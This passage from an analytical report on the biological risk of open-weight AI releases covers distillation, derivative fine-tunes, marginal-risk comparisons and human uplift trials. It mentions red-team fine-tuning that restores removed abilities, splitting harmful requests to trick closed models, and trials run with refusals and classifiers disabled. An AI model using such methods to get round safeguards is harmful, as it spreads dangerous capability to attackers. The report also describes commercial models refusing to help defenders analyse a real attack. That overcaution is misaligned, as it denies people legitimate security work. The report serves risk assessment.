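log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the next token. The sum does not depend on the teacher's internals, so the student's owner needs only the teacher's text, not its weights. In principle, the same method can transfer hazardous skills if the teacher has them and produces text that demonstrates them.

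### What R1 added to Llama and Qwen

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company also fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples produced with R1. DeepSeek published the fine-tuned versions for anyone to download.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested two of the Qwen models under the same conditions before and after distillation. The tests included AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

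| Qwen2.5-Math model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 28.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 51.7% | 84.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 20.7% | 52.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | AIME 2025 | 8.7% | 39.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 64.3% | 94.1% |

The 2025 exam took place after DeepSeek published these models, so they cannot have memorised the answers. The "before" scores are for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Alibaba's finished versions would have scored higher, so the table somewhat overstates what R1 added. DeepSeek says its versions also beat Alibaba's finished ones.

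The two Llama models that DeepSeek trained scored 50.4% and 70.0% on the AIME 2024 math test, while GPT-4o, then a well-known closed model, scored 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the larger Llama model scored 65.2% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Neither test measures biological risk, though GPQA Diamond is closer because it includes some biology.

No release test of the original weights could have included this addition. Meta published Llama 3.1, the source of the smaller Llama model, in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, which DeepSeek calls the first reasoning model. Even a tester at Meta who was highly skilled at fine-tuning would have had no R1 to train Llama with. In the earlier notation, A(t, b) gained a powerful new member in January 2025. DeepSeek then released the result for free, so even people with almost no budget could use it.

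Another DeepSeek experiment suggests a gap in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. DeepSeek took two copies of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and trained the other only on R1's outputs.

| Training given to the same 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
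| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

OpenAI also relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Apart from using o3 to prepare one dataset, it did not report training gpt-oss on a stronger model's biology answers. DeepSeek's evidence suggests that such training could have produced a higher score.

Distillation may improve gpt-oss less than it improved Qwen. Gpt-oss was already a reasoning model at release, whereas the Qwen model learned to reason from R1's examples. Still, a developer with a stronger private model could distil it into the open one before release and measure the result. This would give a reasonable forecast of what outsiders will be able to do once equally strong teacher models are public.

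### Whether the ability comes from the base, the teacher or the data

A sufficiently thorough release test might have found an ability that the model already had before distillation, but no amount of work on the original weights alone would have revealed one that came from the teacher model.

Rathi and Radford favour the view that pretraining gives a model its capabilities and later training mostly makes them usable. The small size of some distillation datasets supports this. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions, which beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. A thousand solutions can hardly teach a model mathematics from nothing, so most of the skill must have been in the base model already.

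The base model also determines how much a student model learns from the same training data. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) reports results for three Qwen models after training on 105,000 examples from the same teacher.

| Student's size | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 16.7% | 34.3% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 43.3% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
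| 14 billion parameters | 46.7% | 51.5% | 54.4% |

These are scores after training only. The larger models presumably started higher too, so the table can't show how many points each one gained.

But the base model cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models started from identical weights, and the one distilled from R1 scored 26 points higher on AIME than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Perhaps the weaker model had the same ability and reinforcement learning failed to bring it out, in which case OpenAI's method could also miss a good deal. Or perhaps distillation added ways of solving problems that the model would not have developed without R1. Either way, testers who used reinforcement learning alone would have underestimated the ceiling.

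Further training probably affects reasoning and factual knowledge differently. DeepSeek's R1 and its earlier model V3 share the same base, but R1 had extra training in reasoning, which helped far more with solving problems than with recalling facts. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, compared with V3's 39.2%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. In the studies of filtering, facts missing from the base model came back only when someone supplied them through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

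A careful biology test at release can show more about what a model knows than about what it may later do with that knowledge. A model that was trained on the relevant papers but reasons poorly could improve a great deal once a better teacher model is available, while one that reasons well but lacks the facts would depend more on new data or retrieval.

### Chains of derivatives

People often fine-tune models that someone else has already modified. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce and extend R1, lists many such cases. Alibaba's smallest Qwen2.5-Math model scored about 11% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distillation raised the score to 28.9%, and another group's reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.1%, producing DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. The same two steps raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from about 21% to 55.5% and then to 69.8%. Neither Alibaba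 nor DeepSeek needed to know what the next group planned to do with its model.

Any rule that considers each step separately can miss gains that accumulate over a chain of models. Suppose developers agree to repeat the biology tests whenever they raise a model's score by more than 5 points. If three groups in succession each add 4 points, none of them has to repeat the tests, but the last model scores 12 points higher than the one its original developer tested. That is more than the 8-point margin in the earlier example.

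The groups might not notice their own contribution. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillation repeatedly on AIME 2024 and got scores from 56.7% to 80.0% with no change to the model, so a single run of this 30-question exam cannot detect a 4-point gain. The same variation can also make a derivative look better than it is. In *A Sober Look*, the model Open-RS2 scored 31.3% after further training, against 28.7% for the distilled model it started from, but the uncertainty in each figure was larger than the difference.

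The intermediate steps can be lawful. *Evo 2*, a retrospective by Arc Institute, which led the model's development, reports that scientists fine-tuned Evo 2 to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and may help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. This shows that a specialist can get much more out of published weights than the general model offered, though nothing in the account suggests that the derivative is dangerous to people. If the specialist publishes the result, the next user starts from there. METR noted that OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did not cover a company that did this.

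Abilities can also pass between models that share no weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Thinking Machines built Inkling from scratch but used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in its final training phase. Some of Inkling's abilities may therefore come from Kimi, but Inkling is not a derivative of Kimi in the sense used here, and tracing copies of Kimi's weights would not lead to it.

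Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for harm. It is also hard to say when a derivative has become a new model that needs its own test. Legal definitions aside, the two obvious criteria are how much training somebody added and how much the model's abilities changed.

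The amount of further training is easier to measure than a change in ability, but it can be badly misleading. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and less than $80 of training restored abilities that developers had deliberately removed from a protein model. A company might spend far more teaching a model to write in a new language without affecting its biology abilities. A change in ability is the better criterion for safety, but somebody has to test the derivative to detect it.

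### Costs, lost skills and scarce data

There are good reasons to doubt that outsiders will improve most models much. Large models cost more to retrain than small ones, and fine-tuning for one subject can damage a model's other abilities. Expert data on the hardest parts of biology is also scarce, which may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

Maiwald and colleagues' results give some support to the cost argument. Retraining their 3-billion-parameter model took roughly four times as much computation as retraining the 650-million-parameter one, so computation rose about in proportion to size. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters it rose faster, roughly with size to the power of 1.7. Scaling up from $80 for their largest model, a model forty times the size, with 120 billion parameters, would cost about $3,200 to retrain on the slower trend and $40,000 on the faster one.

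This extrapolates very roughly from protein models to much larger ones, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting. Even so, at either figure the attacker with $1,000 could not afford the work, while the attacker OpenAI had in mind, with a seven-figure budget, could afford it and might then publish the result.

Developers have not found an easy way to make models harder to train in biology after release. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology documents to the training data, hoping this would make a model harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the knowledge. At best, the models learned slightly more slowly, and in many cases their scores on multiple-choice questions rose. The researchers suspect that even false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

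Competent training seems to cause only a small loss of general skill. The protein models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins as they regained skill with viral ones, but at 650 million parameters the loss was less than a tenth of the gain. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 86.1% for V3. An attacker who wants help with one subject could easily accept losses of this size. Careless training can do more damage, as FAR.AI found when its altered models wrote worse answers.

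The shortage of expert data is a more serious limit, but its effect depends on the kind of model. It does little to limit models trained on protein and DNA sequences, because most of these sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive sequences, and they find it encouraging that their models needed data from a particular viral family to predict it well. Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 generalised poorly to distant viruses, which is consistent with that result.

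Language models need a different kind of data, such as explanations of why an experiment failed and what an experienced scientist would try next. Much of this knowledge is tacit. Even after training on OpenAI's purpose-built dataset, gpt-oss still scored below the experts on ProtocolQA.

Distillation weakens the protection that scarce data provides, and this effect grows as teacher models improve. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 solutions instead of having mathematicians write them. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this because a program can check the final answers and discard the wrong ones. Checking a laboratory plan may require a specialist or an experiment, so a teacher's mistakes are more likely to end up in the student. How long scarce data will hold back open-weight models in biology therefore depends on how good the available teachers become at laboratory troubleshooting,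 and on whether safeguards block their answers. Railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the experts' average on the VCT, which suggests that closed models already contain the knowledge, though their developers' safeguards still limit how much of it a student could be trained on.

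## Comparing a release with models already available

A developer cannot predict every scaffold, dataset or teacher model that will appear after release, but it may not have to if the same additions also work on models that anyone can already download. Suppose a better search tool comes out next year and makes a new open-weight model dangerous. If the tool makes an older open-weight model just as dangerous, withholding the new one would have prevented very little.

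This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. Absolute risk is the total risk at a given level of capability, regardless of who supplied that capability. Kapoor and colleagues set out the marginal-risk framework for open models in 2024. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), they argued that an open model's risk has to be measured against its substitutes. They also traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to easy customisation and weak monitoring.

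### When later additions cancel out

In the earlier notation, M(w, a) is the score that weights w get on a biology test with addition a. The contribution of w is

M(w, a) − the highest M(v, a) of any model v that is already public

The addition a appears in both terms, so it cancels out if it raises every model's score by the same amount. Suppose a new model scores 50, the best existing one scores 48, and somebody then publishes a scaffold that adds 9 points to each. The scores become 59 and 57, so the new model still contributes 2 points, and its developer could have calculated that difference without foreseeing the scaffold.

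A model's contribution also tends to shrink as stronger models become public. This usually makes it easier to defend a claim that the model adds little, even as accumulating additions make it harder to defend a claim that the model is safe in absolute terms. One exception is when a later model owes some of its ability to the earlier one. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Kimi K2.5, so treating Inkling as an independent alternative to Kimi would understate Kimi's contribution.

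The comparison can mislead if an addition, such as access to tools, helps one model more than another. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Inkling led gpt-oss-120b by 14.8 points without tools and by 27.0 with them. Two models that tie without tools could be far apart with them, so a developer should compare models using the best additions it can find for each.

### How developers have used the comparison

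OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public. It found that on most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing, and concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. OpenAI also had a reason to go ahead that didn't depend on other models, since even the maliciously fine-tuned version stayed below its High level.

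Thinking Machines relied more on the comparison, mainly asking whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company says that finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility would make harmful capability easier to use.

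Meta made a similar comparison for a programming model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that the model consistently performed at or below the level of similar open models on biology tests. One of those models was gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had released gpt-oss partly because it added little to what rival models could already do, and Meta then used it as part of the baseline for its own release.

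### Rivals without the same additions

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so it compared M(w, a) for its own model with something closer to M(v, a₀) for the others. This comparison overstates how much gpt-oss adds, which is the safer mistake for a developer trying to show that its model adds little.

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and count a model as available when attackers cannot fully use it. OpenAI treated a helpful-only version of o3 as a stand-in for what people might get from a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. That is a reasonable upper estimate, but the public could not download that version of o3.

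For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio gave 52 models a set of prompts, including 398 that it thinks models should refuse to answer for the general public. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all of these, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. An open-weight model no more capable than a closed one can therefore still add a good deal to the help the public can get.

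The comparison also depends on measuring rival models consistently, and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish. Two government assessments report different scores for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives it 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published later the same month, gives it 24%. A developer hoping to show a contribution of 2 or 3 points could change the result by choosing a different published score for the rival model.

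### Models that are no stronger but easier to use

A model can add to the risk without scoring higher than existing models if more people can afford to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one.

The developer should repeat the comparison for each attacker budget, because a budget limits which models an attacker can run as well as which additions they can use. Suppose somebody now released a small model that matched K3 in biology. Without separate budgets, the formula would give it a contribution of zero. But the release might raise the best score available for $1,000 from 46 to 56 while leaving the best score available for $1 million at 58 (these numbers are invented). Its contribution would then be 10 points for an attacker with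 $1,000 and 0 for one with $1 million.

Running costs differ by even more than hardware requirements. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. DeepSeek got less far in the simulation, but on shorter tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50.

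Ease of fine-tuning matters too. Thinking Machines says Inkling does not meaningfully broaden access to dangerous capability, because people can already download models that are as strong or stronger. That is a good argument about strength, but it does not settle whether Inkling is easier to adapt. A tester could find out by fine-tuning Inkling and those models to the same biology score and comparing how much data and computing each one needed.

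### A series of small steps

The marginal test has a more serious problem when many developers use it in turn, because small increases can add up. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 points and the best public model scores 49 with the best known additions. Each developer agrees to release a model only if it raises the best public score by no more than 4 points. Three successive releases could each pass this test and together raise the score to 61.

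| Release | Best public score before | Score of new model | Contribution | Below 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 52 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 52 | 55 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 55 | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 58 | 61 | 3 | No |

All four releases pass the marginal test, and Developer D's adds no more than Developer A's did. Yet together they raise the best score by 12 points and take it past the threshold.

Later additions make this worse. If somebody publishes a scaffold after release C that adds 4 points to every model, model C rises to 62 and crosses the threshold before D releases anything. The scaffold doesn't change any developer's marginal calculation, because it raises new and existing models equally, but it still raises every model's score. The marginal argument therefore works despite unknown additions only because it leaves out absolute risk.

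OpenAI warned in its own study of gpt-oss that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open-weight releases could push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". It also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

One solution is to keep the baseline fixed. If the developers in the example compared every release with the original score of 49 and allowed a total rise of 10 points, A, B and C would pass and D would fail. But this amounts to an absolute limit of 59. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for High is similar because newer open models do not raise it.

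New releases improve on existing models by different amounts. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 was larger, at least in cybersecurity. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

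### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon an open model will match today's best closed one. There seems to be no published estimate of this gap in months for biology. SecureBio says closed models are ahead by around four months, but does not tie the figure to any biology test. SecureBio's public dashboard could supply a proper estimate, because its Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch AI's index of general ability.

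The most careful estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. AISI had not tried especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

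Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, though the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* says this figure relies on a generous definition of catching up. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

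The gap can also widen when closed models improve suddenly. Kimi K3, released after AISI's estimate, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models. In the simulated attack, the American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for K3. On ExploitBench, they gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and the gap in biology could be smaller or larger than in cyber. It may be smaller for written knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, which includes some biology, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, whereas on ExploitBench they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. The GPQA scores may be close partly because the test is now too easy to separate strong models. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions,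 but it measured only how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

The gap between open and closed models may be larger in practical biology. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analysing biological data, found that the best open-weight models often produced workable analyses but were less consistent than closed models and more often failed to deliver a final result. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could also leave open models weaker in sensitive subjects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for K3's cyber results, since a model cannot learn from answers that the other model refuses to give. Closed developers also block many biology answers, and some open developers remove hazardous biology from their training data.

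### Whether one developer's restraint achieves anything

People who favour release argue that withholding one model achieves nothing once an equivalent is public. The timing of recent releases partly supports this argument. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. If Z.ai had kept its model private, the stronger K3 would still have been available 41 days later to people with enough chips to run it.

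Commey makes the argument more precise by asking whom a restriction delays. In his model, each group finds a substitute at a steady rate of λ per year. If the released model would give a group q units of useful capability, release raises the group's expected capability after t years by

q × e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. He assumes opportunistic attackers have almost no substitute. The results after one year are as follows.

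| Group | Chance of having a substitute without the release | Share of q that the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | About 100% |

With these rates, withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders sophisticated attackers, but it hinders opportunistic attackers most. The claim that restraint achieves nothing therefore holds only for people who would soon have had something equivalent anyway. The rates are assumed rather than measured, and when Commey varied his assumptions, each of the four policies he compared, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, came out best in some cases.

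The benefit of open weights to defenders is easiest to see in cybersecurity. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but these refused to process the real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. In biology, SecureBio found that almost every model it tested answered almost every harmless biology question, so defenders there may lose less when a model stays closed.

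Others want a fixed limit on absolute risk, whatever rival developers do. *ABC-Bench* (2026) cites a proposal to keep especially dangerous capabilities out of the next generation of widely available models, particularly open-weight ones, but give accredited researchers access to those capabilities after identity checks. It suggests developers should limit all models' help with evading DNA-order screening, and could offer different levels of access to some less sensitive skills.

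A fixed limit's main advantage is that it would stop developer D. It would also stop two companies with equally dangerous private models from each justifying a release by saying the other is about to publish. A marginal comparison can avoid this second problem by counting only models that people can already download, but it still allows the series of small steps.

A fixed limit has two weaknesses of its own. Somebody has to decide where to set it, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* predicts that dangerous biological capability will emerge along a spectrum, with no single clear line. The limit also binds only the developers who accept it. If one company publishes a model well above the limit, the others prevent much less harm by staying below it.

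The case for a fixed limit is therefore strongest before any public model has crossed it, because a developer that holds back can still keep the capability from spreading. Once one has, it becomes more useful to compare a new release with the models already available, provided developers repeat the comparison for attackers with small budgets. A release that adds nothing for a well-funded group may still be the first dangerous model that someone with $1,000 can run.

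## Whether higher scores mean that more people could cause harm

A benchmark score measures how well a model answers written questions or completes software tasks. Causing biological harm also requires a person to do physical work, with or without the model's help. Researchers disagree about how well the scores predict whether people could do that work with a model's help, and since 2024 several groups have run trials with people to find out.

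### Knowledge, materials and laboratory skill

A language model mainly supplies knowledge. SecureBio contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where an AI agent can find a flaw, write an attack and carry it out entirely on a computer. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials, get access to equipment and make experiments work.

People can accept the same test scores and still disagree about the risk, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20% of the people who might attempt an attack could work out what to do, 10% could get the materials and 10% have the laboratory skill. If these are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2% of them could overcome all three obstacles. If a model raises the 20% to 80%, the final figure rises to 0.8%. A sceptic can point out that more than 99% would still fail. Someone more worried can answer that four times as many would succeed, and that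 one success could cause a catastrophe.

The obstacles partly depend on the model, though. A model that is good at troubleshooting makes up for some missing skill, and an agent that can get past the checks on DNA orders makes materials easier to obtain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends that policymakers support more precise accounts of how a model would lead to physical harm, and experiments that test those accounts with clear controls in realistic conditions.

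### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Laboratory skill is the most disputed obstacle because so much of it is tacit. Tacit skill covers muscle memory, expert judgment that people could write down but seldom do, and know-how that only a team as a whole has.

Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* presents the sceptical view that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and not from reading. If that is right, most novices would be unable to do the work even with help from a model that had a perfect virology score, and scores could keep rising with little effect on the risk.

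Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups easy skills with hard ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and to follow a written procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

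Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 as evidence that these skills are common. They also give examples of amateurs working at home, which are more relevant because the sceptics' claim is about people who, unlike students, have no teachers.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a stronger argument from Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND. They think tacit knowledge breaks down into smaller abilities, many of which a model could explain in words. Their main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training and learned to build a bomb from online sources. They consider his work more complex than much of the lab work in molecular biology. The case shows that one determined person can teach himself a difficult technical skill, but it doesn't show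 how many others tried and failed. Living cells may also go wrong in ways that chemicals don't.

### Trials on paper and on computers

An uplift trial gives some people a model and others only the internet, then compares what they achieve. Meta reported an early one in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Two more appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) tested novices on questions and computer work, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reported a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. In July 2026, Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published results from a large planning trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

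| Trial | Participants | Task | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Teams of two with low or moderate skill | Plan a fictitious attack in six hours | No significant uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 novices without a science background and 47 with one | Answer questions or complete computer tasks, for up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
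| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without (P = 0.759) |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* | 139 non-experts in biology, more than 500 overall | Write or revise an attack plan | No material uplift |

Unusually, Meta's trial included several of the additions that outsiders might make. The teams with Llama 3 could use web search, ask questions about hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance, and run calculations in Python and Wolfram Alpha. Experts scored the plans on scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success, among other things. Neither the 70-billion-parameter model nor the 405-billion one produced a significant gain, and Meta concluded that releasing them was low-risk.

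Meta says it calculated in advance how many teams it needed, but it published neither that number nor the size of the difference between the groups. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how large an effect the trial might have missed. Meta also does not say whether it removed the model's refusals or trained it further in biology.

Amazon's trial had three groups. One planned with a model from the start, one planned without a model, and one planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model. A gain counted as "material" if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the gain for radiological weapons met this standard.

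That rule is demanding, so it could have missed a smaller gain in biology. Still, the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, and the plans did not become materially better.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that the novices' accuracy was still low, at about 5% without models and 17% with them. The models often did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

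### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. The main difference was that participants had to do the work by hand. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for parts of a virology workflow, with goals but no procedures. Active Site randomly chose which participants got models as well as the internet.

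The main measure was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, and five of the 76 without. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of finishing all three tasks is the product of the chances of success at each one, so few people manage it and one or two lucky participants can change the result.

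The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect is unlikely. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

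These results give some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But more than 93% of each group failed to finish the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, which fits Revill and Jefferson's argument that communications technology has partly eroded the barrier of tacit knowledge.

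The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

### What the 2025 models got wrong

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It concentrated on a task in which people had to choose pieces of DNA from a list, choose a way to join them, and then join them by hand. The two choices needed only a computer, so a model should have been able to help with them.

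The original analysis counted participants as choosing correctly if they requested the right pieces, even if they also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked laboratory notebooks to see which pieces participants used in their last attempt.

| People in the group with models | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
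| Also chose a workable method | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, about 21% of those who chose correctly succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. In the recount, 41% did. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better.

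If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly in 2025 were probably more capable than the rest, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the lab work anyway. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. The recount includes only people with models, so it cannot show how far ahead of the internet-only group they would have been.

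### Why a null result can age

A trial measures how much particular models help particular people with the tools available at the time, and all of these can change. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser adds that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and that others may need months to build useful tools around a new model.

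Meta's result became outdated in this way when DeepSeek published its distilled versions of Llama. The Active Site trial used only closed models. Open-weight models usually catch up with closed ones within a year, so people can probably now download models that give better advice than the trial's participants got.

Automation may reduce even the need for practical laboratory skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and its developers did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work with it. But equipment like this could make a model more useful without any change to its weights.

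None of this shows that a new trial would find large uplift. In the recent Amazon trial, expert-level instructions did not lead to materially better plans in biology. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. A novice may ask the wrong question, fail to notice a mistake or carry out a sound plan badly in the lab. The reanalysis removes one reason for the 2025 result, and only another trial can show how much difference that makes.

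### What a release test would have to measure

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews hundreds of papers on what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Newer benchmarks partly close this gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because the tidy charts in older tests may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. But it still tests AI agents, and developers need a test that includes people to measure how much a model would help them.

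For an open-weight release, a trial that could say something about harm would need at least the following.

- The participants would resemble the attackers the developer is worried about, including people with some training as well as novices.
- They would use the model without its refusals, with the best additions available, and have enough time to learn to use it well.
- One comparison group would have only the internet, to measure the model's total effect. Another would also have the best open-weight models already public, to measure what the release adds.
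- The outcomes would include physical work on harmless stand-ins and the problem of obtaining materials, as well as written answers.

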